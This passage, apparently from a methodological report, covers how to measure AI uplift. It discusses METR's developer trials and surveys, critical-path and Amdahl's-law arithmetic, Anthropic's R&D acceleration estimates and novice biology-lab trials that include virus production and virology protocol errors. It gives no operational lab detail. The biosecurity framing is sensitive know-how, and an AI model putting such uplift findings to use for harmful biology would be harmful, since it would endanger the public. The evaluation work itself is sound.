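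The main reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the time saved. Suppose AI cuts half of a developer's tasks from 10 hours to 9 and the other half from 20 hours to 2. One task of each kind then takes 11 hours in total instead of 30, a saving of 63%. If the developer submits only the first kind, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because METR never sees the withheld tasks.

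METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to put up with a day of slow work.

Developers were sometimes less likely to complete a task in the trial if METR had forbidden AI for it, and one developer completed none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the longest ones, averaging only the completed tasks underestimates how long work takes without AI.

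The time records were unreliable too. Some developers did something unrelated while an AI agent (a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps) worked, and then found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. Some also told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example because they wrote more tests or documentation in one of them. A difference in time could therefore be partly due to a difference in quality.

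METR listed several ways to redesign the study. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade people to follow the rules. Assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop participants from holding back particular tasks. But even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone a fixed task, which it tried later in the year.

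### A fixed task and an older AI as the baseline

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4).

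Researchers can check a script's running time at any point, so METR did not need to choose a pass mark in advance. It could take the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result as the target and look up when the Fable 5 group reached it. This measures the horizontal gap between two curves, as a fixed-result study should. But the target comes from the same experiment, so if the Opus 4.6 group happened to perform unusually badly, the target is too easy and the speed-up looks too large.

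Nobody had to work without AI, and everyone did a task that METR had chosen, which removes the main reasons developers had for refusing to take part or holding back tasks. But the 1.8 is the speedup from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6, so it excludes any time Opus 4.6 already saved. If the same result would take 16 hours without any AI, Opus 4.6 doubles a person's speed and Fable 5 makes them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 saves no time on this task, 1.8 is the whole effect.

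An older AI is the right baseline for measuring what a new release adds to what people already have, but a poor one for measuring how far AI has changed what people can do. If a developer releases three models in a row, and each makes people 1.8 times as fast as the last one did, people end up 5.8 times as fast as they were before the first. A safety test that compares each model only with the one before could miss this total because no single step looks dramatic, so the tester should keep one early baseline throughout the series.

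The pilot also measures more than planning uplift, because the models could write code as well as give advice. The 3.6 hours saved therefore include work that people would otherwise have done themselves. A third group, whose model could answer questions but not write code, would help to separate the time saved by advice from the time saved by code writing. The saving would probably be smaller for a physical project such as the spectrograph, because the AI system cannot do the physical work.

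METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its research posts, and the pilot covers only one task. Making a script faster suits AI well because a model can make a change and immediately test whether it helps. Few steps in planning a long project give such quick feedback. The result is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up other tasks.

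### Keeping the old timings

As fewer people work without AI, the baseline changes. *Cyborg evals* (2026) argues that nearly all software engineers now depend on language models and would be slower without them than engineers were before such models existed. Its example is a task that took people 8 hours without AI in 2024 and takes them 20 hours without AI now. The figures are hypothetical, but they show how much the choice of baseline could matter. If a person with AI does the task in 4 hours, AI makes them twice as fast by the old timing and five times as fast by the new one.

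The new timing is better for estimating what would happen if people lost their AI tools tomorrow. The old one is better for estimating how much more people can do with AI than they could before, because it isn't affected by the skill they have since lost. Lost skill makes AI look more useful, which is the opposite of the bias in METR's second trial, where missing tasks made it look less useful. Nobody knows whether the two biases cancel out.

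Researchers could use old human timings as a fixed unit, much as economists state prices in the money of one chosen year. If a task took unaided engineers 80 hours in 2022, it counts as 80 hours of 2022 work however long it takes now. A person who finishes it in 10 hours with AI does 8 hours of 2022 work per hour. If a later model cuts the time to 5 hours, that rises to 16. No one has to repeat the task without AI, and results from different years stay comparable.

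The old timings have weaknesses. The people timed then were not randomly assigned alongside today's participants, so differences in skill or motivation can look like uplift. Solutions to old tasks may be in the models' training data. Newer models can also do many of the old tasks alone, and timing a person who only presses a button doesn't test whether AI helps people plan. Researchers then need longer tasks, which may have no timings from before AI, and it is hard and expensive to find people who will spend up to 30 hours on each one.

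*Cyborg evals* therefore recommends comparing people who use the current AI with people who use the next one, as METR did in its pilot. Researchers could also link a series of these comparisons to an old timing of people working unaided, by doing one early comparison on the same task. Errors would add up with each comparison, so a shorter series is better.

When there are no past timings for a task, people estimate how long it would take. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups research tasks by how long they would take a person, and reports that agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If the time estimates were too high, and many of these tasks would really take a person one hour, the agents are less capable than the label suggests. The rise could still be real if the time estimates did not become more inflated over those months.

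### Asking people how much time they saved

Someone who has just finished a task with AI knows how long it took, but has to guess how long it would have taken without AI and never finds out if the guess was right. METR's first trial is valuable because it also timed the same developers on similar tasks without AI, so METR could check their estimates. METR puts the average error at 40 percentage points. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the developers must have believed that they took about 20% less time. METR knows of no other study that compares estimated and actual time savings for the same people and the same measure.

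Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people can use AI to speed up tasks that have little value, such as making an interactive chart for data that nobody needs to explore.

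Both figures are open to doubt. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who like AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that knowing about the trial made their answers more accurate, though it concedes that they might have over-corrected. It also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two, and is confident that both had overstated the gain.

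METR's respondents were moderately consistent across questions, which is some protection against careless answers, but a person who overrates AI will tend to do so in every question. The respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that developers were slower with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they leave some doubt about the recalled gain.

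METR ran into the same difficulty at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Staff reported dramatic uplift, but METR found these reports "challenging to interpret", according to its assessment as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also used benchmark scores and other records.

Some researchers ask what people would give up to keep their AI tools, which makes respondents consider a trade-off. The median respondent in METR's survey would sacrifice 29% of their salary for a month's access. OpenAI's researchers would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff to keep coding agents for three months. These trades were hypothetical, and METR considers its survey answers weak evidence, partly because some people offered more than their whole salary. The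 answers also measure how much people value AI, which can't be converted into hours.

METR thinks transcripts of people's work with AI could be another check. It analysed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, to find an upper limit on their gains. Transcripts show what people did with AI, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

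Risk assessments often depend on estimates of this kind from specialists who did not do the work themselves. For example, the UK AI Security Institute judged that AI might cut plasmid design from weeks to days. Specialists may be more accurate than METR's developers because they can compare many people and have no personal stake in the work having gone fast, though they may be less accurate if they have forgotten how long a beginner takes. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, and defining exactly what they should estimate. In a laboratory, the closest equivalent might be a supervisor who has watched many students do the same job.

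In METR's trial, the developers believed that tasks took 0.79 times as long with AI as by hand, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, which is about 1.5 times what the developers believed. If a specialist says that AI cuts the optical part of the club's plan from 20 hours to 8, an error of the same proportion would mean that the work really takes 12 hours with AI, and the saving is 8 hours instead of 12. Other people with newer tools may make a larger or smaller error, so it would be a mistake to apply the factor of 1.5 to every estimate.

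Measuring the specialist's own error would be better. The club could ask for a separate estimate for each part of the work, such as choosing a lens or checking that the camera fits, and then time a few volunteers on two or three of those parts. If the specialist expected AI to save 3 hours on choosing a lens and the volunteers saved 1, the club has reason to reduce the other estimates too. If the estimates are close to the measured savings, the club can trust them more for the parts that take too long to time.

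## From hours saved to a shorter project

Saving 12 hours on the optical part of the plan may not finish the club's spectrograph 12 hours sooner. If another member needs three weeks to choose a camera, and nobody can order parts until both jobs are done, the member designing the optics finishes early and waits. The time a faster task saves the whole project depends on what else has to happen before the next step can start.

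### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another, and its length determines the earliest the project can finish. In the club's project, the critical path is planning, buying parts and building, which take an expected 34 weeks. Learning to align the optics is not on it because the learning takes 6 weeks and can be done during the 8 weeks the parts take to arrive.

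Suppose an AI tutor cuts the learning from 6 weeks to 3. The members then wait 5 weeks for the parts instead of 2, and the club still finishes after 34 weeks. A study that timed only the learning would correctly show that AI halved it, but the project is no shorter.

Speeding up a step on the critical path helps only until another chain of steps becomes the longest. If the supplier delivers in 4 weeks instead of 8, the club saves 2 weeks, not 4, because it now has to wait for the members to finish learning. Using the AI tutor to halve the learning time would then save another 2 weeks.

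Uncertain delivery times also affect how much time faster learning saves. Suppose the parts are equally likely to take 4 weeks or 12, so the average is still 8. If they take 4 weeks, the club waits 6 for the learning, and if they take 12, it waits 12, an average of 9. If learning takes half as long, the waits are 4 and 12 weeks, an average of 8. Faster learning now saves a week on average, because learning is sometimes on the critical path.

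### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. It works for projects as well:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. The club's planning takes 6 of the 34 weeks, so f is about 0.18, and AI makes it three times faster. The result is 1 / (0.824 + 0.059), or about 1.13, and the project takes 30 weeks. (The 26 weeks in the club's original comparison also include the time saved by fewer failed attempts.)

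Even instant planning would leave 28 weeks of other work, so no planning assistant can make the project more than 1.21 times faster this way. Near that limit, better AI makes little difference. Making planning a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster would save the club only about half a week more.

The formula holds when the steps follow one another, speeding up one step leaves the others unchanged, and the project keeps the same steps. The share f therefore has to be a share of the critical path. Adding up all the club's activities, including 6 weeks of learning, gives 40 weeks. If the learning goes twice as fast, the formula then gives a project speed-up of 1.08, but the true figure is 1 because the learning is not on the critical path.

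### Plans that shorten other steps

Better planning can save time in other steps too, because a plan determines what those steps are and when they start. Suppose the grating that spreads the light into colours takes 8 weeks to arrive and the club's other parts take 3. The AI system points out that the club can choose the grating after 2 weeks of planning, so the club orders it then and it arrives in week 10. Planning still takes 6 weeks, and the other parts arrive in week 9. The members finish learning in week 12, so building starts then, 2 weeks earlier than before.

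The club can save another 2 weeks by running more steps in parallel. If some members learn to align optics on borrowed equipment while the others plan, building can start in week 10, when the grating arrives. This only works with enough people, since a lone builder cannot plan and practise at the same time.

An AI system can save more time by finding a design that is quicker to build. Suppose aligning the optics takes 2 of the 4 weeks in each building attempt, and the AI system finds a design that uses a ready-aligned module, so each attempt takes 2 weeks. If the club still expects five attempts, building takes 10 weeks instead of 20. That saves more time than the whole planning stage took, though part of the gain would disappear if the module took longer to arrive. If delivery took 12 weeks, the delay would raise the project's total from 24 weeks to 28.

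| Change to the project | Building starts after | Expected total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 weeks | 34 weeks | 1 |
| Learning takes half as long | 14 weeks | 34 weeks | 1 |
| Planning is three times as fast | 10 weeks | 30 weeks | 1.13 |
| Grating ordered early | 12 weeks | 32 weeks | 1.06 |
| Grating ordered early, learning during planning | 10 weeks | 30 weeks | 1.13 |
| Ready-aligned module | 14 weeks | 24 weeks | 1.42 |

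In the last three rows, the club spends as long on planning as it did without AI, so a study that timed only the planning would find no uplift. To measure these savings, researchers could ask specialists how long each step would take in plans made with and without AI, then calculate each plan's critical path. Only savings that the people without AI missed count as uplift, because a good book might also recommend ordering the grating early.

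### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Switching to a different route is an example of a wider problem, which is that AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people can do the tasks they did before AI was available.
- Uplift in value is how many times more they achieve in the same working time, when they are free to choose different tasks.
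- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the tasks they do now would take them without AI.

Under certain assumptions, uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks. METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pieces of code. The old tasks would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 1.33. The new tasks would take 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 1.5.

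The uplift in value must lie between these two figures. With AI, the engineer could do the old day's work in 6 hours and use the other 2 hours to do a third more of the same mix, producing 1.33 times the value. Any other mix the engineer chooses must be worth at least as much. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new day's work in 8 hours but chose the old day's work instead, so the old day's work was worth at least two-thirds as much as the new day's. The uplift is therefore at most 1.5. For example, if value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pieces of code, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

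The gap widens as the speed-up grows. In another of METR's examples, a piece of code takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, and the three figures are 1.67, 2.24 and 3.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the inequality for people who have a fixed amount of time and choose the best mix of tasks. The proof assumes that AI doesn't make any task slower and that doing twice as much of every task is worth twice as much. It also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task, which the developers in METR's first timing trial did not. METR accepts that the inequality could reverse if people misjudge the speedup, or if they spend time on AI now to get better at it later.

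The assumption about doubling suits a day of office work better than the club's project, because the club wants one complete spectrograph. Cunningham and Whitfill also define uplift in value as the least time needed to reach a given goal without AI, divided by the least time needed with it. Suppose the club's usual design takes 100 hours of work without AI and 80 with it. An alternative design needs many calculations, and takes 150 hours without AI but only 50 with it. The club would choose the usual design without AI and the alternative with it. The uplift is 1.25 on the usual design and 3 on the alternative, but the club's time falls from 100 hours to 50, an uplift of 2. With a fixed goal, the inequality requires only that people take the quickest route available to them.

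Researchers who fixed their list of tasks before AI was available are measuring uplift on old tasks, so their result is probably too low. In this example, they would time volunteers on the usual design and report 1.25. If they sampled the work people now do with AI, they would report 3. To find the true figure of 2, they should tell the volunteers what the instrument has to do and let them choose the design.

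A fixed list of tasks gives a lower bound only if researchers measure the speed-up on those tasks as people used to do them. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They assume that people use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that Claude makes that work five times as fast. Their list of tasks comes from an older database of occupations, so the estimate should be too low. METR thinks it is probably too high, because the fivefold figure comes from the requests people brought to Claude. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph may save 80% of the time on that paragraph, but not on every document a translator handles.

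Uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill describe "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. One of the two began to build personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would have taken months without AI, but he had not thought them worth building, so they were probably not worth much to him. In a harmful project, the equivalent would be a detailed simulation that the actor did not need. Counting the months it would have taken by hand would greatly overstate how much AI helped the project.

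### The pace of a whole programme

Adding up task savings requires knowing how much faster each task became, where it sits on the critical path and what people did with the time they saved. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attempted such an estimate for Anthropic. The company had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his modelling.

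How much a project shortens depends heavily on how far code can replace other work. In the discussion of Kwa's note on LessWrong, one reader considers a case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions and each takes up half of the working time. Even if coding took no time, people could then write only twice as much code, as Amdahl's law would suggest. An eightfold increase means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of it is worth less. Another reader reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

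The alternative is to measure how fast the whole programme moves. If the club built one spectrograph after another and the time for each fell from 34 weeks to 26, it would know, without timing individual tasks, that it had become 1.31 times as fast. The figure would include every delay, change of route and wasted hour. But if two retired opticians had joined in the same year, the club couldn't tell how much of the gain came from AI.

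METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach. During its 11 weeks at the company, METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in one year the company made about as much progress as it would have made in two at the old pace. METR judges the overall acceleration to be about twofold, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

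*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also warns that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. However, the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

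Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, though METR gives them very little weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under Amdahl's law, these answers could be consistent with the 1.9 figure if the twelvefold gain applied to about 52% of the critical path and the rest took as long as before. But Cadillac tasks or overestimates would explain the gap just as well.

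### What caused the acceleration

Faster AI progress does not by itself show what caused the speedup. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. New training methods may explain that acceleration without any help from AI. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, to human research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this.

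METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration since October 2025. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

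Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the company's acceleration to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more computing power (compute) for their experiments, since ideas are of little use until someone tests them. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, a gain of 46% instead of 100%.

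Which share is right depends partly on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, it would not have bought it without AI, and the whole gain counts as uplift. A regulator who wants to know what would happen if companies could not expand their computing power for experiments has to keep the two contributions separate. Tadepalli favours restrictions of that kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures that could help with this, including the share of research spending that goes to capital.

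The 1.9 also doesn't measure planning uplift, because the AI wrote code as well as giving advice, as it did in METR's fixed-task pilot. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still contributes mainly by assisting researchers rather than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. A programme-level estimate for physical projects would need its own data, such as how long a series of similar instruments took before and after AI.

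METR also looked for the kind of bottleneck that Amdahl's law implies, where work that AI does not speed up ends up taking most of the time. It saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the result.

### The twofold threshold

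Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, according to a post that thezvi quotes. The data are consistent with her view but don't settle it, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above 2. If the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes, the figure is about 1.7 with METR's 80% share and below 1.5 with Tadepalli's. A single year is also a short time to call an acceleration sustained, especially when other causes produced much of the early speedup.

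In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

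## Failed attempts and dead ends avoided

On average, the astronomy club fails four times before its spectrograph works. At 4 weeks each, the failures take up 16 of the project's 34 weeks, more than planning and buying parts combined. Avoiding some of them, or ending them sooner, could save more time than faster planning.

An AI system can help at three points. Before building, it can point out that a design won't work, so the club never tries it. During an attempt, it can recognise early signs of failure, so the club stops after one week instead of four. After a failure, it can explain what went wrong, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Researchers need different evidence for each, because a rejected design leaves no failed attempt to count, stopping early shortens failures without reducing their number, and a good explanation has no effect until the next attempt.

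### The arithmetic of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier results, the club will need 1/p attempts on average, including 1/p − 1 failures. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of succeeding within n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When the AI system raises p from 0.2 to 0.25, expected failures fall from 4 to 3. If the club gives up after three attempts, its chance of success rises from 49% (1 − 0.8³) to 58% (1 − 0.75³).

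Rejecting bad designs could produce this whole improvement. Suppose half the designs the club might choose cannot work, and the club builds a workable design correctly 40% of the time. If it picks a new design for each attempt, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the AI system catches two in five of the unworkable designs before building starts, 62.5% of the remaining designs are workable, and the chance rises to 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25. Catching all the unworkable designs would raise the chance to 0.4, and the club would need an average of 2.5 attempts to succeed. Rejecting designs could not raise the chance further, because 60% of attempts at a workable design fail through construction mistakes.

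Stopping failed attempts early saves time even if the chance of success, p, doesn't change. The expected building time is the length of a successful attempt plus the expected number of failures times the length of a failure. If p stays at 0.2 but the club recognises every failure after one week, building takes 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 weeks instead of 20. A study that recorded only how many attempts succeed would find no uplift.

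| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected failures | Length of a failure | Expected building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI system | 0.2 | 4 | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Better plan | 0.25 | 3 | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Failures recognised early | 0.2 | 4 | 1 week | 8 weeks |
| Both | 0.25 | 3 | 1 week | 7 weeks |
| Wrong advice | 0.15 | 5.7 | 4 weeks | 26.7 weeks |

Once the club recognises failures early, a better plan saves only one more week of building, because each avoided failure would have been short.

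The 8-week estimate is based on a perfect early check. If the check catches only half of the failures, the average failure takes 2.5 weeks and building takes 14 weeks. If it catches them all but also stops a quarter of the attempts that would have worked, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls to 0.15 and building takes 9.7 weeks. False alarms do little harm here because starting again takes the club only a week. They would matter more if each attempt used up an expensive part.

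### When the advice is wrong

An AI system that speeds up planning can still make a project longer if it gives bad advice. Suppose it cuts the club's planning from 6 weeks to 2 but recommends an unreliable way of mounting the grating, which lowers the chance of success per attempt to 0.15. The club now needs 6.7 attempts on average, and the project is expected to take 2 + 8 + 26.7 = 36.7 weeks. That is nearly three weeks longer than without AI, so the uplift is negative. Researchers who timed only the planning would report that AI made planning three times as fast.

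The club breaks even when the chance of success is 1 in 6, or about 16.7%. A fall of just over three percentage points therefore cancels four weeks of faster planning. Few trials are large enough to detect such a small change.

The harm from wrong advice depends on when people notice it. While preparing the pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take video and sound. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This mistake probably wastes a few minutes, because anyone can see that the button is missing. If an AI system recommends the wrong material, the person may notice nothing until the attempt fails, and may then blame their own technique.

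Novices are especially vulnerable to bad advice because they often can't recognize a wrong answer or think of the question that would reveal the mistake. The same advice might save time for an optician, who would ignore the bad parts, but waste a beginner's time.

### When attempts are not independent

The formulas use a constant chance of success, but people usually learn from failure. Suppose the club's chance is 0.2 at first and rises by 0.1 after each failure. The expected number of attempts is then 2.96 instead of 5. If the AI system's explanations double what the club learns, so that the chance rises by 0.2 each time, the expected number falls to 2.51, which saves about 1.8 weeks of building.

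A better plan also saves less time for a club that learns from its failures. If the chance of success starts at 0.25 and rises by 0.1 after each failure, the club expects to need 2.68 attempts, and the better plan saves 1.1 weeks. The simple formula gave 4 weeks for the same improvement because it assumes that the club's failure rate without help stays constant.

People can also repeat the same mistake. In the case where half of the designs cannot work, suppose the club keeps its first design however often it fails. Its first attempt still succeeds with probability 0.2, but its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is just under 50%, compared with the formula's 89%, because more practice won't help if the design is unworkable. An AI system that persuaded the club to change its design after every second failure would raise the ten-attempt figure to 85%. The formula cannot show this benefit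 because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures.

Because some clubs are better than others, the overall success rate can fall with each attempt even if no club gets worse with practice. Suppose half of all clubs have a 30% chance of success on every attempt and the other half have a 10% chance. Then 20% of first attempts succeed but only 17.5% of third attempts, because more of the better clubs have finished by then.

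The Los Alamos pilot is one of the few uplift studies that reports first and second attempts separately. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded and one of the five without it. On the second, one of the two remaining people with AI succeeded and one of the four without it. (The paper says that three people without AI had succeeded after two attempts, but its own account of the attempts adds up to two.)

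If the second attempts had the same chance of success as the first, we would expect 4.2 successes with AI after two attempts and 1.8 without. The actual numbers were 4 and 2. But with so few people, these results are consistent with participants learning a good deal between attempts or nothing at all. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, including before the second attempt, so a success on that attempt may be due to their help.

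The pilot is also too small to show that AI helped. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as wide as three first-attempt successes in one group and one in the other would appear in about half of studies this size. The pilot is more informative about where people failed. One person failed on the first day. On the second, three of the remaining four people without AI failed, as did two of the five with it. Everyone who reached the third day succeeded. The paper recommends splitting a procedure into segments that people can start even if they failed the previous one, so that researchers can see where AI helps.

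### Counting failures that never happen

Researchers can compare clubs with and without the AI system and treat the difference in failures as the number avoided, because they cannot observe avoided failures directly.

As in a timing study, the comparison has to include people who never succeed. Suppose 100 clubs without AI and 100 with it can each make at most three attempts. On average, the clubs without AI make 244 attempts in total and 49 succeed, while the clubs with AI make 231 and 58 succeed. Dividing successes by attempts gives the correct chance of success per attempt, which is 0.2 without AI and 0.25 with it. Among only the clubs that succeeded, the average number of attempts is 1.85 without AI and 1.81 with it. The effect almost disappears because both averages leave out the clubs that would have needed more than three attempts.

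A count of attempts misses the dead ends that people abandon before building anything. To find them, researchers can ask people to log each approach they consider, how long they spend on it and why they drop it. Suppose four of ten clubs without AI each lose two weeks on a design that needs a lens nobody sells, but only one of ten clubs with AI does. The AI saves each club an average of 0.6 weeks. If it also leads two of its ten clubs to spend a week studying a type of detector they can't afford, the average saving falls by 0.2 weeks, to 0.4.

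Logs can also help researchers correct their own counts, as the notebooks did in the eight-week biology trial. But these records take a long time to read. In its lessons from helping to run that trial, METR (2026) asks how researchers could search hundreds of pages of AI conversations for wrong advice.

An AI system may also persuade people to abandon a design that would have worked. The log would then wrongly record a dead end avoided, and nobody would discover the mistake. To estimate how often this happens, specialists could review a sample of the rejected designs without knowing which ones the AI system had advised against.

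### Fatal errors in written plans

When trying out a plan would be dangerous, specialists can read it instead and count the errors that would make it fail. This count is more useful for predicting failure than an overall score, which can be high even if the plan has a fatal mistake.

Anthropic counted critical failures in a virology trial of its Mythos Preview model. According to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the company's evaluations, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so some of the variation between models may be chance. These figures compare AI models with one another, so they don't measure uplift over the internet alone.

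The effort that a drop from 6.6 errors to 4.3 would save depends on what people can do after a failure. If they have only one attempt, the plan must contain no fatal errors. If errors occur independently and the number in a plan follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that a plan has none is e^(−6.6), about 1 in 735, when plans average 6.6 errors, and e^(−4.3), about 1 in 74, when they average 4.3. The chance rises tenfold, but almost every plan still fails. In practice, errors probably cluster in the worst plans, so both chances would be somewhat higher.

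If people can try again and each failure reveals one error, the better plans lead to 2.3 fewer failed attempts on average. If the first failure reveals every error, the two sets of plans lead to almost the same number of failures. Someone who learns quickly from failure therefore gains less from a plan with fewer errors.

These counts depend on the specialists' judgement. A vague plan may contain few identifiable errors because it makes few definite claims, so specialists should also count missing steps. Two specialists may also disagree about whether an error is fatal or only causes delay, and having both mark the same plans would show how often they disagree.

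### Attempts in a real laboratory

The largest trial of AI help with hands-on biology lasted eight weeks and involved 153 novices, who could make as many attempts as they liked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the participants had all the equipment but had to work out which methods to use. The AI group had mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

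The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

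The results for each task, including a warm-up in pipetting and an extension in measuring RNA, are more informative:

| Task | Succeeded without AI | Succeeded with AI | Median attempts without AI | Median attempts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
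| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is weak evidence of a modest benefit and stronger evidence against a very large one.

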